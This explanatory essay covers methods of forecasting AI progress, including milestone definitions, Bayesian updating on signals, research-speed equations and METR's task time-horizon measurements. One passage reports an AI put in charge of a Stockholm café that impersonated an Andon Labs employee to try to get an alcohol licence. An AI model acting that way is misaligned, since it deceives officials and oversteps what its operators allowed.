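# Leading indicators and quantitative models as ways of forecasting AI progress

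## What AI timelines are and two ways of forecasting them

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone, such as being able to do all the programming at a leading AI company. People often shorten it to a single year, normally the median, by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Forecasters produce timelines in two main ways. Some watch leading indicators, which are quantities observable now that tend to move before the milestone arrives, such as the length of the tasks AI can finish or the revenue of the companies selling it. Others build quantitative timeline models, which are sets of equations that turn inputs such as computing power and research labour into a spread of dates.

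A median alone leaves out most of the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to 2055, meaning a 10% chance of arrival before 2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2055 or never. The interval extends further after the median than before it because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but could be delayed by decades if some ingredient is missing. Another forecaster might give the same median but an interval from 2029 to 2031. If the milestone had not arrived by the end of 2032, that would count heavily against only the second forecast.

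### Milestones

An AI forecast needs to specify the event it predicts as well as the date, because similar events can get very different dates. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every task. Their median date for machines being able to take over every human occupation was 2116, 69 years later, though the two events are nearly the same.

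Loose wording also makes it impossible to tell afterwards whether a forecast came true. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI whose intellectual abilities match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was sceptical of that date. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he first had to turn the description into something checkable. The term in his title, AGI (artificial general intelligence), has no agreed meaning either. Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) defines it as AI that can do over 95% of the work in the economy at a competitive cost, counting jobs that do not exist yet.

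The AI Futures Project, a small group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and now maintains the AI Futures Model, defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI good enough at software engineering that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can also do the rest of the research job. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places SAR roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Going from AC to SAR mostly requires better research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments and research directions to pursue. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it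 could automate all white-collar work.

Defining a milestone by a company's choice avoids relying on a test score that a system might reach without being much use to anyone. But no company will run the experiment, because a firm that had an Automated Coder (AC) would have little reason to dismiss its engineers just to prove it. Outsiders will have to infer from other evidence when AC arrived, and could reasonably disagree about the month.

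### Reading signals and running models

Newman's essay is a small, clear example of the first approach. He described the slowest and the fastest futures he found credible at the start of 2025. In the slow one, AI has had no Earth-shaking effect by 2035. Even in the fast one, AGI would be hard to reach before the end of 2028. He then listed signs that an ordinary observer would see if the fast future were under way: AI agents that can follow a coherent plan through several hours of work, continued geometric growth in data centre spending, and at least one fundamentally new technique a year. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

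A single event can also serve as a signal. In April 2026, Anthropic staff reported large productivity gains from the model Claude Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if a fourfold gain were real, but he thought the published evidence of acceleration was extremely limited.

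An invented model with three inputs illustrates the second approach. A forecaster guesses that an Automated Coder needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best system. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold, effective compute grows tenfold a year and the milestone arrives in three years. If a chip shortage cuts the growth of training compute to twofold, effective compute grows only fivefold a year and the milestone takes about 4.3 years. The forecaster may also be unsure of the requirement. At the original growth rate, a requirement of 100 times gives two years and a requirement of 10,000 times gives four. Real models draw every uncertain input at random thousands of times, then calculate a median and an interval from the resulting dates.

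The two approaches overlap a good deal. Models need signals as inputs, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes setting the AI Futures Model's requirement for AC from measured task lengths, from the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, or from revenue. Extending a trend line is also a simple form of modelling, and the same update lists its straight-line and exponential extrapolations as "simple models", next to the full one. For example, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) points out that Anthropic's revenue, at an annualised $47 billion in May 2026, had been growing at a rate of 8,400% a year, and that the same growth would carry it past the world's current GDP in early 2028. That calculation is a model with a starting value, a growth rate and a threshold, and its weak point is the growth rate, which comes from five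 and a half months of data.

The two methods use judgement at different points. Someone following leading indicators decides, usually in their head, how far each piece of news should move the forecast date. A modeller has to commit to numbers and a structure beforehand, then accept the result or explain any adjustment. Modelling still involves a lot of guesswork, but critics can identify the guesses.

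### Effective compute and the research equation

Effective compute combines two sources of progress, more compute and more efficient algorithms, in one measure. If a company trains its next model with twice the compute, using algorithms that need only a third as much compute for the same result, effective compute has risen sixfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats capability as a smooth function of effective compute, without assuming the function's shape. The measure depends on which test defines "the same result", because algorithms can improve faster on one test than on another. A pilot survey by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, and the forecasting organisation FRI defined a tripling of the pace of progress through the growth of effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports signs that some participants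 understood the concepts differently despite this definition.

Training compute grows when companies buy chips. Algorithmic efficiency grows when they do research, and economists have a standard equation for that. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and F combines K and L into research effort. The constant θ sets the scale. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for wasted effort when many people work in parallel. When φ is below 1, returns diminish, so each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the one before. For instance, if φ is 0 and λ is 1, a company that has doubled the efficiency of its algorithms must also double its research effort to keep improving at the same percentage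 rate. If AI doubles research productivity once and productivity then stays at that level, the rate of progress therefore does not stay doubled.

The simplest common choice for F is the Cobb-Douglas form, which multiplies the inputs after raising each to a power. With exponents that Kwa (2026) takes from Greenblatt, it reads

research speed-up = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the work of human researchers. If compute stays fixed, a labour uplift of 2.83 speeds research up by a factor of only 1.77, and doubling the speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. If labour stays fixed, tripling compute speeds research up by a factor of about 1.6. So AI can make researchers three times as productive while less than doubling the pace of research, and much confusion about AI progress comes from treating these as the same claim. The second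 claim is about AI-attributable acceleration, which is the factor by which AI's own contribution raises the pace of progress above its historical rate.

The number also depends on which kind of progress is being measured. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies the formula only to the discovery of better algorithms and gives labour and compute roughly equal exponents, so the labour uplift must be the square of the algorithmic speed-up. But algorithms supply only part of the growth in effective compute. If they supply half, and chip purchases continue at their old rate, algorithmic progress must run three times as fast to double the total, which requires a ninefold labour uplift. Cotra's range is four to nine, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. She also warns that a tenfold uplift is closer to every researcher living through ten days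 for each day that passes outside, which employing ten times the staff would not achieve.

Cobb-Douglas makes the strong assumption that, with enough labour, research can go arbitrarily fast on a fixed stock of chips. It is the middle case of a more general family of formulas, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), that lets the modeller set how easily one input can replace the other. If labour and compute are complements, each needing the other, a fixed stock of compute limits how fast research can go. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates how much this limit depends on the elasticity chosen. Over the range of values he reports from economics, unlimited labour would speed up software progress by between about 2 and about 100 times.

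The data have not settled whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution using data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. When they measured research compute directly, the elasticity was 2.58, where 1 is Cobb-Douglas, making the two inputs easy to substitute. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. Both results rely on 27 observations and on the assumption that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. The difference matters most once AI can replace human researchers, because better algorithms then provide more AI labour, which in turn improves the algorithms. Whitfill and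 Wu show that if the inputs are complements, this loop makes progress explode on fixed hardware only if φ exceeds 1. They find such a value implausible because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

### Accuracy, transparency and responsiveness

An accurate forecast has a central estimate close to the outcome and honest uncertainty. Judging the uncertainty takes many forecasts, because a forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the truth about eight times in ten, and things given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty. Milestones such as SAR have not yet arrived, so graders have to check quantities that a forecast implies along the way. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised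 to about 75% as more data came in. The AI Futures Model faced a harder test in November 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported faster progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues estimate that even the model's most aggressive version had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. One such miss could be bad luck, but repeated misses would show that the model's probabilities were wrong.

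A forecast is transparent if an outsider can check both its inputs and its reasoning. For a model, this means an outsider can change one number and get a new date. For a signal, the outsider needs to see the measurement and the argument for why it should move the date. A published equation may still use guesses as inputs, and a sound measurement may rest on evidence that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic also stated in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress, but Kwa could not assess that estimate because the company had not published its method. At the start of 2025, Newman thought the most important question was probably how much AI was accelerating AI research, and he doubted that anyone outside the leading companies would be able to see the answer.

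Responsiveness is how quickly and correctly a forecast changes when the world does. Checking it requires the date the evidence became available, the date and size of the revision, and later evidence on whether the revision went in the right direction. For example, the AI Futures Project reported that its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 between the end of 2025 and April 2026. A quick revision is not enough, because opinion about AI can shift even when the pace of progress hasn't. Wiblin spent the turn of the year preparing a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, and the mood reversed just as he finished the research. Yet the composite capability score he trusts most had been rising two to three times faster than before since September 2024, including during the months of pessimism. It can also be hard to tell whether the pace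 has changed. Epoch AI, the research group behind that score, found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on its other measures but none on an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools.

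## How an observed signal should change a forecast

A signal should change a forecast only to the extent that it is likelier under fast progress than under slow progress. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, makes this exact. It uses odds, so a 30% chance becomes odds of 3 to 7:

new odds of fast progress = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the signal if progress is fast, divided by the probability of seeing it if progress is slow. Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a 30% chance, then sees a signal that had an 80% chance of appearing if progress is fast and a 40% chance if it is slow. The ratio is 2, so the odds of fast progress double from 3:7 to 6:7, and its probability rises to 46%. Even an impressive signal should not change the forecast if it was 80% likely either way.

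The forecaster still has to turn her updated chance of fast progress into a timeline. Say she thinks an Automated Coder has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. The signal then raises her overall chance of arrival by 2030 from 25% to 33%. This result depends on inputs that are guesses. If she had thought the signal 60% likely under slow progress instead of 40%, her chance of fast progress would have risen only to 36%.

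A second signal of the same strength should raise her probability of fast progress from 46% to 63% if it is independent of the first, but often it isn't. If the second signal mostly repeats the first, it might have a 90% chance of following the first under fast progress and an 80% chance under slow progress, which should raise her probability only to 49%. In the winter of 2025–26, for example, programmers raved about coding agents, Anthropic's revenue surged and the rental price of old AI chips began to climb. All three would follow from coding agents becoming reliable enough to use, so they are not three independent signals.

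A forecaster should also update when a signal fails to appear. In the original example, the signal had a 20% chance of not appearing under fast progress and a 60% chance under slow progress, so its absence should lower her estimate of fast progress from 30% to 12.5%. If she updates only when signals appear, she will drift towards expecting fast progress regardless of the actual pace.

### Newman's list, two years on

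In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman makes the same comparison without numbers by describing a slow and a fast future and looking for observable differences between them. Writing the slow future in detail is useful because it shows which impressive developments would not be much evidence for the fast future, since they happen in the slow one too. In the slow future, reasoning models keep setting benchmark records, AI becomes as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, and AI doubles the speed of the people looking for the next breakthrough.

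In the slow story, AI stays limited to self-contained problems with clear right answers, which are only part of most jobs. If AI makes someone ten times faster at half of their work, they finish all of it only about 1.8 times as fast. Most of Newman's indicators therefore test whether AI is moving beyond such problems.

Newman first looked for signs that reasoning generalises, namely another major step in reasoning models during 2025 and gains on questions without a clear right answer. Models have clearly improved at mathematics and programming. In May 2026, for example, a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. The evidence of gains in other areas is good but less direct. Wiblin cites GDPval, an OpenAI test of tasks from 44 professions, on which the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, the human's answer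 won less than 5% of the time against Claude Fable 5. However, AI graders did the later scoring and the tasks are well specified, so GDPval is weak evidence of progress on the messier work that Newman had in mind.

The signal of agents working in open settings has only partly appeared. Wiblin describes a Stockholm café where the company Andon Labs put an AI in charge. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. It also missed ordering deadlines, which left the café without food or coffee on some days, and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On AA-Briefcase, a test built from month-long office projects, Fable fully completed about 3% of tasks. Wiblin thinks AI has gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at such work. This is progress, but less than Newman expected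 by 2026 on the fast path.

People now use AI for long software tasks. By December 2025, programmers were posting games and apps that Claude had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that, with an hour or two of written guidance, his agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of human work on large software projects. He chose projects on which the AI could easily check its own results. When he tried to automate small research projects, poor judgement was the biggest obstacle.

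Adoption has spread well beyond early users, with millions of people trying agents through Anthropic's Claude Cowork. But Newman wanted to see AI fit itself into a job as a new employee would, and we can't tell from user numbers whether the AI adapted or the users did. Industry capital spending of perhaps $600 billion in 2026 fits the fast path. So does the release of Claude Mythos Preview, reputedly five times the size of its predecessors, although it came in April 2026 and Newman had hoped to see a much larger model before the end of 2025.

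The indicator most clearly missing is a fundamentally new technique each year. Newman especially wanted one that would let AI keep learning on the job, and in July 2026 Wiblin could find no progress on that. His best explanation for the improvement in agents was that more data, more computing power and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had made each step of a long task less likely to go wrong. But Newman allowed in a footnote that a breakthrough might come from ordinary progress crossing some unnoticed threshold. The agents of late 2025 could count as a breakthrough of that kind, which makes the indicator hard to score.

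The absence of the breakthroughs on Newman's list matters only as much as fast progress depends on new techniques. One reader replied to Newman in 2025 that scaling up existing methods might be enough to make AI companies' researchers work as if they were ten times faster, and gave this about a 20% chance by January 2027. In November 2026, Cotra put the labour uplift at Anthropic at very roughly tenfold. If she is even close, research sped up greatly without those breakthroughs, so their absence was weak evidence for the slow future.

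Newman doubted that outsiders would be able to see AI speeding up AI research, and for most of two years that doubt was largely justified. Outsiders had to rely on evidence such as staff surveys. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic issued in February and concluded that its survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the framing was poor, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Enthusiastic staff might well report large gains in either future, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Better evidence came only when Anthropic let METR's researchers examine its internal data for about 11 weeks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that this review found capabilities improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. That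 takes a much larger labour uplift than the twofold one in Newman's slow story.

### A signal that did not arrive

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and training larger models. If that case was right, AI might have reached a time horizon of eight hours by August, meaning it could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. But GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, reached only about three hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

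In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. These changes imply that he treated the evidence as nearly twice as likely if AI would miss the 2029 date as if it would meet it, but only about 1.2 times as likely for the 2033 date. The smaller update for 2033 makes sense because steady progress was evidence against a sudden leap but also against AI leveling off soon, and the latter made the early 2030s look more plausible.

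He also checked what the earlier date would require. For AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, the time horizon would have to double every 96 days. It had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, and he expected it to double about every 170 days from then on. He gave the faster path a 25% chance, and thought automating the rest of the research job would probably take well over a year after that.

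One reader suggested that Greenblatt was reacting too strongly to a single product, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than to impress. Greenblatt answered on the Redwood Research blog that most of the update came from the whole year's evidence and that GPT-5 only prompted him to write it up. This is a good answer, because one company's commercial choices could explain a modest GPT-5 in either future, but not why no other company had reached eight hours.

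The miss was narrow, however, because at a doubling time of 135 days, going from three hours to eight takes just over six months. By April 2026, Greenblatt had raised his probability for the same date to between 26% and 30%, depending on how strictly he defined automation. According to Redwood Research's account of the reversal, when Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 beat his expectations, he treated this as fairly weak evidence, because some models will be large jumps by chance. He updated more when Opus 4.6 beat expectations that he had already raised. He also noted that more useful AI speeds up AI research, but that he should not count this again because his forecasts already assumed it.

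Someone who handles evidence correctly will still sometimes move away from the truth, so the reversal doesn't show that the August update was a mistake. It does suggest that a delay of a few months can greatly change a forecast that rests on one deadline. Greenblatt calls his own probabilities unstable. Forecasters who watch the same measure will also tend to shift their forecasts together, and one commenter on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* worried about how much everyone was relying on METR's time horizons.

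### Telling a jump from a trend

Greenblatt had another reason for caution in August 2025. Progress that year looked about 50% faster than the historical rate, but the data also fitted a one-time jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by growth close to the old rate. Suppose a capability score normally rises by one point a month and a new model puts it three points ahead of trend. A year later, the score will still be three points ahead if this was a one-time jump, but 15 points ahead if the model marked the start of growth at two points a month. The two cases look identical on the day of the release, so the forecaster has to wait for more measurements or give weight to both.

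A jump and a faster trend can also come together, and Epoch AI found both when reasoning models arrived. It can be hard to tell at the time which has occurred, as it was with Mythos. On Anthropic's internal capability index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in three, and over the next two months the pace seemed to return to normal. In July 2026, Wiblin leaned towards a one-time jump that came from training a much bigger model, but warned that two data points were too few to be sure. That caution was justified, because the doubled pace that METR reported in November covered the whole year to October.

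### Fixing thresholds in advance

A forecaster who follows enough indicators will probably see a startling rise in at least one of them, whether AI progress is fast or slow. Suppose she gives fast progress a 30% chance and watches 20 independent measures, each with a 20% chance of a startling rise if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. A rise in one measure that she picked beforehand has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should raise her forecast to 46%. But the chance that at least one of the 20 rises is 99% if progress is fast and 88% if it is slow, a ratio of about 1.1. If she waits to see which measure rises and then calls it the important one, her forecast should increase only to 33%.

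The remedy is to write down the measure, the threshold and the date before the result is known. Benjamin Todd did part of this for revenue in 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic had been growing faster than OpenAI and gaining market share. Todd wrote that if Anthropic kept growing about tenfold a year once it had most of the revenue, AI as a whole would be accelerating, but if it slowed to OpenAI's rate, the old trend would have continued. He said to watch the next three to six months. Writing for Redwood Research in November 2025, Greenblatt also set a deadline for checking Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI. He proposed counting the forecast as false if AI obviously could not automate any of several listed kinds of work by the start of July 2027.

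Someone still has to judge whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, where AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read the same policy alongside METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed it already. There was a similar disagreement about whether the models Anthropic had in July had passed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered that they may already have. Both disagreements are about how to read the evidence, and a fixed definition at least stops either side from changing what counts as crossing the threshold.

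Thresholds also stop working when the test runs out of hard questions. By July 2026 the best models had reached the top of METR's range of tasks, where very fast and moderate improvement produce nearly the same score. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

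## Task time horizons as a signal

METR's time horizon measures AI capability in units of human work. The 50% horizon, the length of task that an AI completes about half the time, was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and is about a working week for the best models of late 2026. The horizon has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate, and extending the trend gives a date for month-long or year-long tasks. That date depends heavily on the doubling time, and published estimates range from about seven months to less than three. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) traces the influence of METR's chart of this trend, from newspaper comparisons with Moore's law to the campaign for slowing AI down.

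### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version introduced in January 2026, has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each comes with full instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail. A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. METR counts debugging a complex system as a long task, since each fix reveals the next problem.

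METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. These contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average and get the same instructions as the AI. They typically make about four attempts at each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate.

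METR then connects the AI model to a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. It runs the model about six times on each task, within limits on time and the amount of text the model may produce. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

The results are mostly passes on short tasks and mostly failures on long ones. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to them:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

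Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the task's length in human time. METR chooses h and β separately for each AI, to match that AI's results as closely as possible, and gives less weight to tasks that have many close relatives in the collection. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives

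80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, reports that METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8, and the same curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

Finally, METR plots the horizon of each leading model against its release date, with horizons on a logarithmic scale. If the points lie along a straight line, growth is exponential, and the slope gives the doubling time. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so the method does not itself produce a straight line. In March 2025, METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves and found that the exponential fitted much better than the other two.

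### Common misreadings

A five-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the AI works alone. An AI that succeeds is usually several times faster, partly because it often writes in one go what a person would write in stages. An agent could also run for three days and produce nothing that would take a person more than an hour.

An AI often succeeds consistently at some tasks near its 50% horizon and fails consistently at others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 passed every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AIs: 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run were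 an independent draw at the predicted odds. A user who learns which tasks an AI can do may therefore be able to rely on it more than "50% success" suggests.

The people METR times also start with little knowledge of the task, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code would often be faster, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. The horizon also applies only to software and research tasks. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote for METR (2026) in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on vision, and he put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. Even within software and research, Naam (2026) points to much shorter horizons in OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work in *The Most Important Charts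 in AI are Wrong*.

### From seven months per doubling to 3.6

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure and reported that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. Its data showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. By August 2025, the pace seemed to be picking up. Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, down from about 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

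METR then changed the tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, it added 73, removed 15 and altered 53, which took the total from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It re-estimated 14 models on the new collection, and the doubling times came out shorter:

| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (5.4 months) | 130.8 days (4.3 months) |
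| Since 2024 | 108.9 days (3.6 months) | 88.6 days (2.9 months) |

The doubling time fell between the two columns because METR revised its estimates for existing models. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The confidence intervals for the period since 2023 overlap a good deal (129 to 211 days on the original tasks and 107 to 161 on the new ones), but the new estimate is not an independent check on the old one, because the two collections share 155 tasks, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). A forecaster who heard in January that the doubling time had dropped by a fifth should have treated the new figure as a better measurement of past progress, not as a sign that progress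 had just sped up.

The latest figures come from METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the doubling time is about 3.6 months and that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished tasks that take a person about a working week. These figures fit METR's December 2025 estimate of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. A 40-hour week is three doublings above that, and three doublings in 11 months is one every 3.7 months.

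Whether a doubling time of 3.6 months counts as an acceleration depends on the comparison. It is about half the original seven months and shorter than the 4.3 months METR found for models released since 2023, but longer than the 2.9 months for models released since 2024. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at tenfold a year, which is also a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute, but by November there was little sign of a slowdown.

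### Tasks that need judgement

For its update, METR also tested models on work where success is harder to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them reportedly considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The count of useful designs is a coarse measure, since a model whose designs are nearly good enough gets the same zero as one whose designs are hopeless. It shows that models fell short in November, but not how fast they are improving.

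There is good reason to expect slower progress on such tasks, because companies train models by reinforcement learning mainly on problems that a computer can mark. Nearly all of METR's original tasks are of that kind. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own finding of faster progress, which rests on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Kwa thinks any benchmark designer will find this problem hard to avoid, because tasks that can be marked automatically can also be used for training. A designer who wants a test that doesn't overstate the models' abilities therefore has to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies build for training. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

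A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months is better evidence for an early Automated Coder (AC) than for an early Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). An AC mostly needs skills that METR's tasks exercise, while an SAR also needs research taste. A model could reach a month-long horizon on checkable software tasks and still choose poor experiments.

### From five hours to a working month

METR takes a working month to be 167 hours. Starting from a horizon of five hours, roughly that of the best model at the end of 2025, an AI has to improve 33-fold to reach it:

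log₂(167 / 5) = 5.06 doublings

At seven months per doubling, this takes 35 months and ends in late 2028. At 4.3 months it takes 22 months and ends in autumn 2027, and at 3.6 months it takes 18 months and ends in mid-2027. METR's original extrapolation, which started from the much shorter horizons of early 2025, gave 2030.

Progress in 2026 has already removed much of this disagreement. If the best horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, a month-long horizon was only about two doublings away. Two doublings take seven months at the fast rate and 14 at the slow one, so even a forecaster who expects an abrupt return to the old trend should expect one by early 2028.

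Someone who needs the AI to succeed 80% of the time has to wait longer. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for a model with a 50% horizon of five hours, its 80% horizon is 55 minutes and must double 7.5 times to reach a working month. That takes 53 months if each doubling takes seven months, 32 months if it takes 4.3, and 27 months if it takes 3.6. The ratio varies between models, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it was about eleven, with horizons of 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%. A ratio that high adds one more doubling than GPT-5's.

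Analysts disagree about how accurate the 80% figures are. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss argues that they are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the 80% horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Alexander Barry's March 2026 note for METR on its modelling choices found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve raise the 80% horizons of recent models, in some cases to double the published figure. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the November rate, and Moss himself thinks his correction moves timelines by no more than about a year.

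METR can't measure time horizons at much higher reliability. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 varied tasks at each length, which is more than it has in total, and nearly all of them would have to be free of faults. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

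The calculation also assumes that the trend stays straight. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that it will eventually bend upwards, because an AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. There is little data on when the bend would come, and the AI Futures Model, which uses the horizon trend as an input, is highly sensitive to its timing. It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. People usually do month-long projects together, but none of METR's tasks when Kwa wrote involved interaction with a person. He concludes that the measure doesn't determine whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with no feedback or only with a manager's usual feedback.

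### At the edge of the task collection

In early 2026 the best models began to pass most of METR's tasks. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She conceded that her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year looked too low. METR's interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the November rate. Time Horizon 1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

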